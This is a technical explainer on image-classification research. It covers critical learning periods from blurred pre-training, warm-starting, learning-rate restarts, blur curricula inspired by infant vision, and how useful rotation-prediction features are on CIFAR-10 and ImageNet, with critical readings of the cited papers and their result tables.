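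Their explanation is that blurred images contain enough real information for the network to build features, but those features leave out fine detail. The network can't learn anything about photographs from noise, correct or incorrect. Similarly, raising animals in the dark lengthens the critical period and has milder effects than raising them in light with distorted vision.

Damaged early filters cannot be the only way for pre-training to lower final accuracy. Random-label pre-training leaves the images intact, so it should allow the network to build good early filters, yet with plain SGD it lowered the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 by almost 29 points. The recipes and networks differ between the experiments, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

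### The Fisher information account

To look inside the network, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly its output depends on its weights. Suppose the network assigns probability $p_w(y|x)$ to label $y$ for image $x$, and someone changes the weights $w$ by a small amount $\delta w$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is then approximately

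$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{w+\delta w}(y|x)\,\|\,p_w(y|x)\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta w^{T} F\,\delta w,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. This matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too big to compute for a whole network. Achille and colleagues used its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which they could estimate cheaply:

$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y|x)}\left[\lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y|x) \rVert^2\right].$$

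The calculation goes like this:

1. Give the network a training image and get its predicted probabilities for the ten classes.
2. Draw a label at random from those probabilities. The true label plays no part.
3. Calculate how the log-probability of the drawn label would change with each weight, square these numbers and add them up.
4. Average over many images and draws.

A large trace means that small changes to the weights would change the output a lot. A weight with little Fisher information can be changed or removed with almost no effect on the output. Achille and colleagues therefore treat the trace as a measure of "effective connectivity", or how much the network uses its connections.

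In normal training, the trace rose steeply at first, then fell as test accuracy began to level off, though accuracy kept improving slightly. The paper interprets this as a phase of memorisation followed by a phase in which the network discards redundant information. The rise and fall lined up well with the sensitivity curve from the sliding-window experiment.

This match is suggestive but not strong evidence that Fisher information controls the critical period. Both curves have a single hump early in training, and Achille and colleagues fitted one to the other using an exponential function with three free parameters. Many quantities that rise and fall early in training could probably be fitted this way. The researchers did check two alternatives, however, the size and spread of the ordinary gradients, and neither followed the sensitivity curve.

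Without blur, most of the Fisher information was in the middle layers, which process the image at an intermediate scale. When Achille and colleagues blurred the images until epoch 100, the information moved to the top layers, and the middle layers remained underdeveloped after the blur was removed. When they removed the blur earlier, the top layers quickly lost some of their information and the middle layers gained some. Upside-down images did not change the distribution. Noise moved the information towards the lower layers, and they suggest that this made it easier for the network to reorganise afterwards.

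The trace of the Fisher information grew higher with blurred images than in normal training, and it stayed substantially higher after the images became sharp. Achille and colleagues think the network had to memorise labels because the images were too blurred to classify.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, instead treat the trace as a measure of how sharply the loss curves. They found that networks generalise poorly when the trace becomes very large early in training. SGD implicitly keeps it small, which they connect to the learning rate's known effect on generalisation. Explicitly penalising the trace improved generalisation significantly. It also limited memorisation, because it slowed learning more on wrongly labelled examples than on correctly labelled ones. If they are right, the blurred network's high trace could be a sign of a training problem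 that a better recipe would prevent.

Achille and colleagues also rejected the idea that blur traps the network near a bad solution, because the final accuracy falls smoothly as $t_0$ grows, whereas a network should either escape from a bad solution or not. They suggest instead that training passes through a narrow region of high curvature before it reaches a wide valley, and that the network gets trapped if the images change after that. A simpler possible cause of the smooth decline is that the learning rate also falls smoothly.

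### How much learning rate is left

Every network got 160 epochs of sharp images, but the size of the steps in those epochs was very different. The learning rate kept falling during the blurred epochs, so when the sharp images arrived it was

$$\eta(t_0) = 0.05 \times 0.97^{t_0}.$$

Adding up the learning rate over the 160 sharp epochs gives a rough measure of how far the weights could still move. It shrinks by the same factor, $0.97^{t_0}$:

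| Epoch at which the blur ends | Learning rate at that point | Total learning rate in the sharp epochs, compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 0.050 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.027 | 54% |
| 40 | 0.015 | 30% |
| 60 | 0.0080 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.0024 | 4.8% |
| 140 | 0.0007 | 1.4% |

By epoch 100, the sharp images had less than a twentieth of the influence they had in the control. Achille and colleagues write that the damage is permanent no matter how much more training follows, but with this schedule more training could hardly have made a difference. The learning rates of the first 160 epochs add up to over 99% of the total that infinitely many epochs would reach.

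The learning-rate schedule could also produce the hump in the sliding-window experiment. If the blur comes near the start, the learning rate afterward is high enough for the network to recover. If it comes near the end, the steps are too small for the blurred images to change the network much. Blur from around epoch 30 to around epoch 70 harms the network while the steps are still fairly large, and leaves a learning rate of only 0.006 for recovery.

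Achille and colleagues answer this objection with a run at a fixed learning rate, which still showed a critical period. This proves that the effect doesn't require a falling learning rate. But the fixed rate was 0.001, which the normal schedule doesn't reach until around epoch 128. The experiment didn't test a high fixed rate, so the network took small steps throughout training and may never have been able to move away from what it learned first.

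### Warm-starting

A separate line of research had already run into this problem with no blur at all. Companies that collect data continuously would like to keep training yesterday's network on today's larger dataset instead of starting again, which engineers call warm-starting. Ash and Adams (2020), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested this by training networks on a random half of the training data until they converged and then on all of it. The labels were correct and the images sharp in both stages. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies on held-out images:

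| Network | Optimiser | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer MLP | SGD | 39.0% | 37.4% |
| Three-layer MLP | Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression | SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Logistic regression | Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The accuracies are low because Ash and Adams used no augmentation, a small learning rate of 0.001 and only two thirds of the data for training. The warm-started ResNets did as well as the others on their training images. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, lost almost no accuracy, which fits the earlier point that a linear model reaches much the same solution wherever it starts.

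Stopping the first stage early didn't help much, since a few epochs on half the data were enough to do harm. Regularisation raised accuracy but didn't close the gap. Ash and Adams then tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate, with learning rates up to 0.1, and found some that did close it. But those networks took about as long to train as networks started from random weights, so the warm start saved no time. Their final weights also had little correlation with the weights they started from, so they apparently recovered by forgetting most of the first stage.

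Ash and Adams found a cheaper remedy, which they call shrink and perturb. Before the second stage, it replaces each weight $\theta$ with

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + \epsilon, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small random number. In a simple ReLU network, shrinking every weight leaves the predicted class unchanged but makes the network less confident. Familiar images then produce sizeable gradients again, so the gradients of the new images no longer dominate. Shrinking should also raise the effective learning rate that Lyle and colleagues use, because that quantity divides by the squared norm of the weights. Halving the weights would make it four times as large.

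Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) investigated the cause of the warm-start gap in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*. The gap appeared with several optimisers and in very deep and very wide ResNets, and it grew when the data arrived in more stages. They also tried giving some layers new random weights between stages, but this closed the gap only when they reset all but the first few layers. This is almost the reverse of the blur results, where the lower layers keep their smooth filters and the middle ones fail to develop.

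Berariu and colleagues suggest that training has an exploration phase, when noisy steps move the weights between regions, and a refinement phase, when the weights settle into the valley they have reached. A pre-trained network already ignores many irrelevant features of the images, such as background patterns. Its gradients are therefore less noisy, so it explores less and settles in a narrower valley, where it generalises worse. If this is true, larger steps should make up for the missing noise. A learning rate ten times higher in the second stage did shrink the gap substantially. They regard this as encouraging but not conclusive, and think the rest of the gap could be due to the high constant learning rate, which prevents refinement.

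### Restarting the learning rate after blur

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, applied the same idea to blur by repeating Achille and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiment with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch. To imitate the 4x blur, Pawlak extended "pixelate", a standard image corruption with severity levels from 1 to 5, to level 9. The accuracies were about one percentage point lower than in the original, but the pattern was the same.

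Pawlak then raised the learning rate back to 0.1 when switching to sharp images. This made the comparison much cleaner, because the main training matched the control's and only the starting weights differed. Most of the accuracy loss disappeared. Higher restart rates gave better final accuracy. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 blurred epochs, when the normal schedule would still have been well above that, left a wider gap than not changing the schedule.

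The restart may not have removed the whole effect, and Pawlak is inconsistent about how much it removed. In the main results, Pawlak reports that the warm-start gap disappears entirely but the blur gap is only "significantly reduced". Pawlak later writes that the restart can "almost completely eliminate" the gap from critical periods, and goes further in the abstract by presenting both problems as avoidable. The more cautious version is probably right, because the restart almost closes the blur gap in the plotted result.

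An incomplete recovery would fit the weight-decay clock that Das and colleagues proposed, which sums weight decay times learning rate over all steps. For Pawlak's schedule, the sum is about 0.65 over 160 epochs after a full restart, but only 0.03 if the blur ends at epoch 100 without a restart. In Das and colleagues' runs, even a sum of 0.94 did not erase the influence of the initial weights. Their clock concerns the size of random starting weights, so this comparison is rough and doesn't explain why the warm-start gap closed completely.

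Lyle and colleagues, who treat critical periods and warm-starting as one problem, automated the restarts. Their method restarts the learning rate when the training loss changes suddenly, which suggests that new data have arrived. They also measured how much a restart changed which units switch on for which images. When the weights had grown during the first stage, this pattern changed notably less in the second, even though the steps were about the same size. Weight growth might therefore also explain some of the blur gap that remains in Pawlak's runs, though weight decay would have limited that growth.

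### Which corruptions do the most harm

Pawlak also used the standard corruptions as pre-training tasks, this time without a restart, so that the differences between them would show. At severity 5, after pre-training on each type, the final accuracy fell into three bands:

| Loss of final accuracy | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| None measurable | Brightness, saturation, spatter |
| Below 2 points | Gaussian blur, defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur, fog, frost, snow, impulse noise |
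| Above 2 points | Pixelate, elastic distortion, speckle noise, Gaussian noise, glass blur, JPEG compression |

Changing an image's brightness or colour intensity preserves its edges and textures. With a fixed learning rate, training on such images first gave slightly higher test accuracy than training only on clean images, probably because the changes act as mild data augmentation. The harmful corruptions disturb the image's fine structure by adding false detail or destroying real detail.

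Of the three corruptions that Pawlak studied in depth, Gaussian noise did the most damage at severity level 5 but the least at level 9, behind Gaussian blur and pixelation. This supports Achille and colleagues' finding about pure noise. Moderate noise leaves a recognisable picture with misleading texture, while heavy noise leaves little to learn from. Pawlak expects that any corruption severe enough to erase all information about the classes would do only as much damage as pure noise.

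Warm-starting on only 1,000 images, 2% of the training set, did more harm than any of the corruptions. Pawlak concludes that overfitting to a small dataset does more damage to a network's ability to learn than training on heavily corrupted images. The learning rate schedule could account for part of this, though. With 1,000 images, an epoch takes only about 8 steps instead of 390. If the learning rate still fell by 3% per epoch, then after 100 epochs it would have fallen by 95%, although the network would have taken only about 800 steps, as many as in two normal epochs. That would also explain why the restart worked so well here.

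Corruption early in training can cause lasting damage that overall accuracy doesn't reveal. Pawlak corrupted only some of the classes in the first stage, and the final networks often confused those classes with visually similar ones. When half the classes had been corrupted, the network misclassified images from each half as classes in the other, but it did not confuse the always-clean classes with one another. Pawlak regards this kind of deficit as harder to detect and less responsive to a restart.

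*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes a similar problem in a network with two inputs, each with its own pathway. The researchers blurred one input for the first epochs of training on CIFAR-10, then trained for 180 epochs with both inputs sharp. The network permanently relied less on the input that had been blurred. Its accuracy fell much less than its use of that input, because it could rely on the other one. The effect was again larger in deeper networks.

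Early epochs seem to have an outsized influence under common training recipes, but the effects of this critical period are much less permanent than the biological comparison implies. *One Period to Rule Them All* (Fukase, Gama and colleagues, 2025) uses this early influence to shorten training. The method tracks the angle between the current and initial weights, and treats the critical period as over when that angle stops changing quickly. It then stops showing the network extra augmented copies of each image, and in some cases also drops part of the training data. This cut training time by up to 59.67% with a negligible loss of accuracy.

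### Removing the blur gradually

In the experiments described so far, the blur disappears from one epoch to the next. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that such abrupt changes are partly responsible for networks losing their ability to learn. They trained networks on long sequences of tasks, such as one set of random labels after another, and faded each task into the next. For random labels, they gradually blended the old labels into a uniform distribution over the classes, then into the new labels. These networks kept their ability to learn for much longer than networks trained with sudden changes.

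Their theory assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped around the current solution and that each small change of task only slightly distorts the bowl. Gradient descent can then follow the bottom of the bowl as it moves. This may not help a network trained on blurred images, because following the old solution could mean keeping its smooth filters. Berariu and colleagues tested a gradual change in a single classification task by slowly mixing the second half of CIFAR-10 into the first, and the gap in test accuracy remained.

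Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, removed blur in steps, and their purpose was to improve the network. Newborn babies see very poorly, and some researchers think this helps them learn to recognise whole shapes before details. For CIFAR-10, Raj and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on this schedule, where $\sigma$ is the width of a Gaussian blur in pixels:

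1. 13 epochs with $\sigma = 2$.
2. 27 epochs with $\sigma = 1$.
3. 160 epochs on the original images.

The method also uses replay. From the second step on, each image gets a blur level drawn at random from all the levels used so far, in proportion to how many epochs each level has. In the last 160 epochs, about 80% of the images are therefore sharp, 13.5% have the milder blur and 6.5% the stronger one. Unlike in pure pre-training, the network sees blurred images until the end of training.

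They tested the networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and on copies with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities:

| Network | Error on clean images, normal training | Error on clean images, blur curriculum | Error on corrupted images, normal training | Error on corrupted images, blur curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-Conv | 6.13% | 6.77% | 31.19% | 27.83% |
| ResNet-18 | 5.24% | 6.92% | 25.03% | 18.78% |
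| ResNet-56 | 6.55% | 10.37% | 28.67% | 20.37% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 14.66% | 16.90% | 33.03% | 29.60% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.07% | 7.66% | 17.00% | 16.39% |

Raj and colleagues report that the curriculum reduced corruption error by up to 8.30 percentage points, with the largest reduction in ResNet-56. They describe the loss of clean accuracy as marginal, and most of the networks lost between 0.6 and 2.2 points. But ResNet-56 lost 3.8 points, which raised its clean error by more than half. The curriculum improved accuracy on test images with noise, snow, frost and several kinds of blur, and reduced it on images with altered brightness or contrast.

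Raj and colleagues present this as a challenge to Achille and colleagues, but accept that the critical-period hypothesis holds for accuracy on clean images. The two results are compatible. Raj and colleagues stopped blurring after 40 epochs, at the lower end of the range where Achille and colleagues saw severe damage, and every network still lost some accuracy on clean images. The gain is on images that Achille and colleagues did not test.

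The more interesting question is whether the early blur itself produces the gain, and their control experiments with ResNet-18 suggest that most of it comes from elsewhere:

| Training | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp images only | 5.43% | 24.60% |
| Blur curriculum with replay | 6.63% | 17.58% |
| One fifth of images blurred throughout | 6.18% | 18.02% |
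| 20 blurred epochs, then 180 sharp, no replay | 20.21% | 23.52% |
| Sharp images first, then increasing blur | 14.95% | 35.98% |
| All images blurred throughout | 67.67% | 68.16% |

Ordinary blur augmentation, applied to a fifth of the images throughout training, gave about 94% of the curriculum's improvement on corrupted images. The curriculum lowered the error on those images by another 0.44 points but raised the error on clean images by 0.45 points, so its early period without sharp images adds little.

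The run without replay comes closest to testing pre-training followed by ordinary training. After 20 blurred epochs and 180 sharp ones, the network misclassified 20.21% of the clean images. This is strange because Achille and colleagues saw severe damage only when the blur lasted at least twice as long. Raj and colleagues attribute the error to catastrophic forgetting, meaning that the network lost what it had learned from the blurred images. It's hard to see why that would raise the error on clean images after 180 epochs of training on those alone, though it might explain a high error on blurred test images. An interaction with Raj and colleagues' learning-rate schedule seems more likely.

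### Copying more of human development

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, changed the sharpness, colour and contrast of the images during training. They took the timing from studies of human vision from birth to age 25, and in their balanced version each epoch stood for two months of life. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, they split each image into patterns of different spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine texture, and deleted the patterns that were too weak for a person of the simulated age to see.

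They trained large networks on datasets of up to 1.5 million photographs, so their results do not apply directly to CIFAR-10. Their main measure was shape bias, the share of decisions that follow shape when a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. People score about 0.96. On the largest dataset, a standard network scored 0.34, with 62.99% accuracy on ordinary images. The version of the diet that favoured accuracy raised the shape bias to 0.70 and the accuracy to 65.03%. A version that favoured shape reached a shape bias of 0.90, and the balanced one reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. Under severe noise, blur and bad weather, the balanced version was about twice as accurate as the standard network.

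Lu and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the three changes. Gradually improving sharpness alone raised the shape bias from 0.34 to 0.41. Gradually improving contrast sensitivity alone raised it to 0.73, and all three changes together raised it to 0.85. They suggest that blurring keeps all the broad patterns, including faint ones that carry little shape information, while the contrast threshold keeps only the strong ones, which mostly outline objects. This suggests that blur is a rather poor stand-in for infant vision, and that what the early images lack matters more than how degraded they look.

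Lu and colleagues found that a network relied less on shape when the same levels of sharpness, colour and contrast appeared in random order during training than when they followed the natural order. This is better evidence for a lasting effect of early input than Raj and colleagues' comparison, because Lu and colleagues' two networks saw the same mixture of images.

In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained networks without labels on videos of objects, using blurred and nearly grey images for the first 30% of training and then switching to the standard method. Limiting the degraded images to the start brings their design closer to pre-training. Their networks recognised both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images better than standard ones did. But they also taught the networks throughout training to treat neighbouring video frames as similar, which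 may explain some of the improvement.

Their blur was also much weaker than the blur in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Its maximum width was 4 pixels on images 224 pixels wide, equivalent to about 0.6 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image, whereas Raj and colleagues started at 2 pixels. A network that starts with such mildly blurred images can still learn much of the fine structure from the first epoch, so it may never develop the purely smooth filters that Achille and colleagues' network ended up with.

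## Frozen features from rotation prediction and from random labels

In the frozen-feature test on CIFAR-10, features from rotation prediction are almost as useful as those from ordinary training with labels. But pre-training on rotation prediction doesn't raise final accuracy when all the labels are available. There is less evidence on random labels, and in one experiment on handwritten digits, training on them produced worse features than no training.

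### Classifiers and untrained baselines

A feature is any number that a layer outputs for an image. The test trains a new classifier on the features of a frozen, pre-trained layer and compares its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the same layer of an untrained network. Untrained convolutional layers are already useful because, even with random filters, they tend to produce similar outputs for similar images. The accuracy reached with the untrained layer comes from the architecture and the new classifier, and only the accuracy above that level comes from pre-training.

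The new classifier is often linear, and is then called a linear probe. Some researchers use a small neural network instead, and others train no classifier and give each test image the class of its nearest neighbours among the training images. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) calls this kind of evaluation the de facto standard for comparing methods that learn without labels.

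The accuracy of the untrained baseline varies widely with the set-up. Gidaris and colleagues got 72.5% on CIFAR-10 from two untrained blocks of convolutional layers. Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, got between 47.3% and 57.8% from an untrained four-layer network, depending on the layer. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning*, got 34% from an untrained ResNet-18. Gidaris and colleagues' figure is so high partly because their classifier had three trainable convolutional layers, while the other two groups used linear probes. Accuracies from different papers are therefore hard to compare, but the margin over an untrained network in the same set-up is still informative.

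### Learning which way is up

Gidaris and colleagues call their rotation-predicting network RotNet. Each training image $X$ goes in four times, once at each angle, and the network outputs four probabilities for each copy. The loss for the image is

$$\text{loss}(X, \theta) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{y=1}^{4} \log F^{y}\big(g(X|y)\,|\,\theta\big),$$

where $g(X|y)$ is the image turned by $(y-1) \times 90$ degrees and $F^y$ is the probability that the network, with weights $\theta$, gives to that turn. A network that always answers 25% for every angle has a loss of about 1.39, and a perfect one has a loss of zero. Putting all four copies in the same batch worked significantly better than drawing one random angle per image.

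Gidaris and colleagues argue that a network has to recognise the objects in an image before it can predict the rotation. This could explain why the task helps with classification even though the angle is random and unrelated to the class. To support their argument, they mapped where a network trained on rotations responded most strongly in larger photographs. The responses were concentrated on eyes, noses, tails and heads, roughly the same regions as in a network trained on class labels.

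Wang and colleagues give a more formal version. Write $A$ for the angle, $C$ for the class and $X$ for the turned image. $A$ and $C$ are independent, but they stop being independent once the image is known. Suppose the picture shows a tall, narrow shape. If it is a standing bird, the picture is probably upright, and if it is a ship, someone has turned it by 90 degrees. In terms of entropy $H$, which measures uncertainty,

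$$I(A; C\,|\,X) = H(A\,|\,X) - H(A\,|\,X, C) > 0,$$

so knowing the class reduces the uncertainty about the angle. Statisticians call this explaining away. Wang and colleagues prove that it happens in almost every case under their model of how images arise, and that adding class information to a network's features then makes the angle easier to predict.

The proof shows that class features would help, but not that SGD finds them, so they tested this. Training a network to predict the class as well as the angle made it slightly better at predicting angles. Penalising a network for holding class information made it worse, by a larger margin. It could still predict many of the angles, so the network also relies on cues unrelated to class.

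Wang and colleagues also compared rotation with six other tasks in which a network predicts how an image was altered, using a ResNet-18 and a linear probe on CIFAR-10. Predicting rotations or upside-down flips gave more than 60% accuracy. Predicting left-right flips, blur, colour inversion, conversion to greyscale or the shuffling of image pieces gave little more than the 34% from an untrained network. They think a useful task has to be hard for a network that ignores the class and easier for one that doesn't. Greyscale fails the first condition because missing colour is easy to spot without knowing the class. Left-right flips fail the second because a mirrored horse looks as natural as the original.

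### Later layers specialise in rotation

For CIFAR-10, Gidaris and colleagues used a convolutional architecture called Network-in-Network, built from blocks of three convolutional layers. They trained versions with three, four and five blocks to predict rotations for 100 epochs. They then trained a classifier with three fully connected layers on the frozen output of each block:

| Network | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
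|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks | 88.26% | 62.09% | | |
| 4 blocks | 89.06% | 86.21% | 61.73% | |
| 5 blocks | 89.76% | 86.82% | 74.50% | 50.37% |

Features from the second block always gave the highest accuracy. In the five-block network, the first block's features reached 85.04%, and accuracy fell steadily after the second block, to 50.37% at the last. That is slightly lower than the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' three-layer MLP on raw pixels.

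Gidaris and colleagues assume that the later blocks specialise in predicting rotations. A fall in accuracy with depth could also come from the architecture, because untrained networks show one too. In the four-layer network of Asano and colleagues, an untrained first layer gave 57.8% and an untrained fourth layer 47.3%. But results for RotNet's third block support the assumption. The block reached only 62% when it was the last one before the rotation output, and over 86% when one or two more blocks followed it. Its depth was the same in all three networks, so its closeness to the rotation output must account for most of the difference. The extra blocks seem to specialise instead, which leaves the earlier ones more general.

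The choice of angles mattered less. With the second block of the four-block network, they got:

| Angles to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0, 90, 180, 270 degrees | 89.06% |
| All eight multiples of 45 degrees | 88.51% |
| 0 and 180 degrees | 87.46% |
| 90 and 270 degrees | 85.52% |

The last network never saw an upright picture during pre-training, which probably explains why it did worst. Turning a picture by 45 degrees requires resampling and cropping, which can leave traces that reveal the angle. In a simplified model, Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information shared between class and transformation, and this bound rises with the number of possible transformations. The result for eight angles doesn't fit that pattern, but the difference of half a percentage point may well be noise, and their model doesn't include resampling artefacts.

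### Rotation features against labels

To compare rotation prediction with training on labels, Gidaris and colleagues kept the first two blocks of the four-block RotNet and added one of two classifiers. One was the fully connected classifier from before. The other was a fresh third block of convolutional layers plus a linear layer, which makes the whole network identical in architecture to the supervised one:

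| First two blocks | Classifier on top | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, frozen | Convolutional | 72.50% |
| Rotation, frozen | Fully connected | 89.06% |
| Rotation, frozen | Convolutional | 91.16% |
| Rotation, then main training | Fully connected | 91.73% |
| Rotation, then main training | Convolutional | 92.17% |
| Trained with labels from the start | Convolutional | 92.80% |

Training the first six layers with labels raised accuracy by 20.3 points over leaving them untrained. Frozen rotation features gave 18.7 points of that gain without using labels to train those layers. They also did better than an earlier method that used hand-designed filters instead of learned early layers, which reached 84.7%, though with a different architecture.

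Rotation pre-training did not raise final accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all 50,000 labels were available. Even after main training had adjusted every layer, the pre-trained network was 0.6 points behind the network trained with labels from the start, a small difference that could be due to chance.

The frozen network's errors were also uneven across classes. It did slightly better than the supervised network on cats (83.5% against 82.4%) and much worse on dogs (85.3% against 89.7%), probably because it labeled more ambiguous animals as cats. Its accuracy was the same on ships and half a point lower on cars. Wang and colleagues name frogs and airplanes as objects whose angle is sometimes impossible to determine. If the usefulness of the features depended closely on a clear upright position, these two classes should have lost the most accuracy, but frogs lost only 0.8 points and airplanes 2.0.

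Rotation prediction helps when labels are scarce. Gidaris and colleagues trained the first two blocks on all the CIFAR-10 images without labels, then trained the third block with 20, 100, 400, 1,000 or 5,000 labelled images per class. The comparison network trained on the labelled images alone. RotNet was more accurate below 1,000 images per class, and its lead grew as labels became scarcer. With few labels, the supervised network misses the information about $p(x)$ in the unlabelled images, but with all the labels it trains on every image.

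They also paused the rotation training every 20 epochs and trained a new classifier each time. The features became more useful as rotation accuracy rose, but the improvement levelled off quickly. The 40 epochs of rotation prediction that Frankle and colleagues used in their pruning experiments therefore seem reasonable.

### What a single photograph can teach

High accuracy from frozen features could come partly from augmentation and partly from the architecture, so it doesn't show that the network learned much from the dataset. To separate these effects, Asano and colleagues shrank the dataset to one picture. They kept the amount of training constant by filling the dataset to its normal size with altered crops of that picture. Each crop had a random position and scale, a tilt of up to 35 degrees, sometimes a left-right flip, and random changes of colour and contrast.

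They ran rotation prediction this way on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The network was AlexNet, with five convolutional layers, and they put a linear probe on each one:

| Pictures used for rotation prediction | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 11.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| 1 photograph | 19.9% | 30.2% | 30.6% | 27.6% | 21.9% |
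| 10 | 19.6% | 30.7% | 32.6% | 28.9% | 22.6% |
| 1,000 | 21.0% | 33.5% | 36.5% | 34.0% | 29.4% |
| 1,281,167 | 18.8% | 31.7% | 38.7% | 38.2% | 36.5% |
| 1,281,167, with class labels instead | 19.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

The first layer learned as much from one photograph as from the full dataset, and the second was within 1.5 points. Early layers mostly detect edges and blobs of colour, which a single detailed photograph contains in large numbers. In the fifth layer, one photograph gave only about a third of the full dataset's improvement over untrained weights, and 1,000 photographs gave about two thirds. Rotation prediction therefore benefits from a large dataset mainly in the deeper layers.

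A second picture, a drawing, gave worse rotation features than the photograph at every layer. Asano and colleagues suggest that light and shadow in small patches of a real photograph reveal which way is up. At least for the early layers, this weakens the claim by Gidaris and colleagues that a network can hardly predict rotations without recognising objects. Training on more photographs improved the deep layers, as one would expect if recognising objects became useful there.

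On CIFAR-10 itself, Asano and colleagues trained a four-layer network on the real training images with rotation prediction. They compared it with a network trained on crops of a single drawing with about as many pixels as 132 CIFAR-10 images. The single-picture network learned from a different task, in which it had to tell real crops from ones that a second network generated. These are the linear-probe accuracies:

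| Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.8% | 55.5% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Rotation, 50,000 images | 64.4% | 65.6% | 65.6% | 59.1% |
| Real or generated, one drawing, no augmentation | 57.9% | 56.2% | 54.2% | 47.8% |
| Real or generated, one drawing, rescaled crops only | 67.9% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 59.1% |
| Real or generated, one drawing, all augmentations | 68.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 63.5% |
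| Class labels, 50,000 images | 66.5% | 70.1% | 72.4% | 75.9% |

Without augmentation, the network learned almost nothing from 50,000 copies of the single drawing. Random rescaling alone raised accuracy by at least ten points at every layer, and with all the augmentations the network did better than RotNet at every layer. Asano and colleagues wonder whether CIFAR-10 images are too small or too sparse to contain much information about orientation.

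Rotation prediction closed about three quarters of the gap between untrained and supervised features in the first layer, but only about two fifths in the fourth. In every layer, untrained weights already exceeded the 10% accuracy of guessing by much more than rotation prediction added. So for a linear probe on a small network, most of the accuracy of rotation features on CIFAR-10 comes from the architecture.

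### Building rotation into the architecture

A change of architecture can also make rotation prediction itself far more productive. Wang and colleagues trained a rotation-equivariant ResNet-18, which has filters arranged so that turning the input by 90 degrees changes the features in a predictable way. They compared it with an ordinary ResNet-18 of similar size, using linear probes on CIFAR-10:

| Augmentation during rotation prediction | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Rotation-equivariant ResNet-18 |
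|---|---|---|
| None | 56.92% | 72.32% |
| Random crops and flips | 57.32% | 82.54% |
| Strong (crops, colour changes and blur) | 59.06% | 82.26% |

The strong augmentation comes from SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture and different features to copies of other pictures. SimCLR reached 89.49%. Wang and colleagues credit strong augmentation with bringing rotation prediction close to that, at 82.26%, but their results suggest that the architecture was responsible. Strong augmentation added about two points in the ordinary ResNet-18 and did no better than plain crops and flips in the equivariant one. The comparison doesn't include an untrained equivariant network, so some of the equivariant network's 23-point advantage might be there before any training.

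The ordinary network without augmentation predicted the training images' rotations almost perfectly (99.98%) but had the worst features. With strong augmentation, it got only 83.26% of rotations right and had slightly better features. Gidaris and colleagues found that rotation accuracy and feature usefulness rise together within one training run, but this evidently doesn't hold across training recipes. Training does less to teach a network about objects when the network has an easy way to predict the angle.

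### Rotation prediction and later methods

Researchers have largely moved on from rotation prediction as a way to train vision networks without labels. Wittscher (2026), in *A survey on design choices for self-supervised learning in computer vision*, groups it with other early methods that predict a transformation. She writes that two later families have "vastly outperformed" them: contrastive methods such as SimCLR, which compare altered copies of pictures, and generative methods, which reconstruct hidden parts of a picture. Medical imaging still uses the older methods, and Wittscher notes that they are good at focusing on the main object.

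The difference is large on ImageNet. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine and colleagues, 2023) lists linear-probe accuracies of 55.4% for rotation prediction, 69.3% for SimCLR, 75.3% for DINO, which trains one network to match the output of another, and 76.5% for training with labels. The last three used the same architecture, but rotation prediction used a different one, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the method.

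These comparisons may also be a little unfair to rotation prediction, because linear probes usually go on the last layer before the output. That is the worst layer to use for RotNet, whose five-block network reached 50.37% there and 89.76% at an earlier block. The choice of layer probably also explains, at least partly, the 57% to 59% from ordinary ResNet-18s. The best frozen features from rotation prediction come from the middle of the network.

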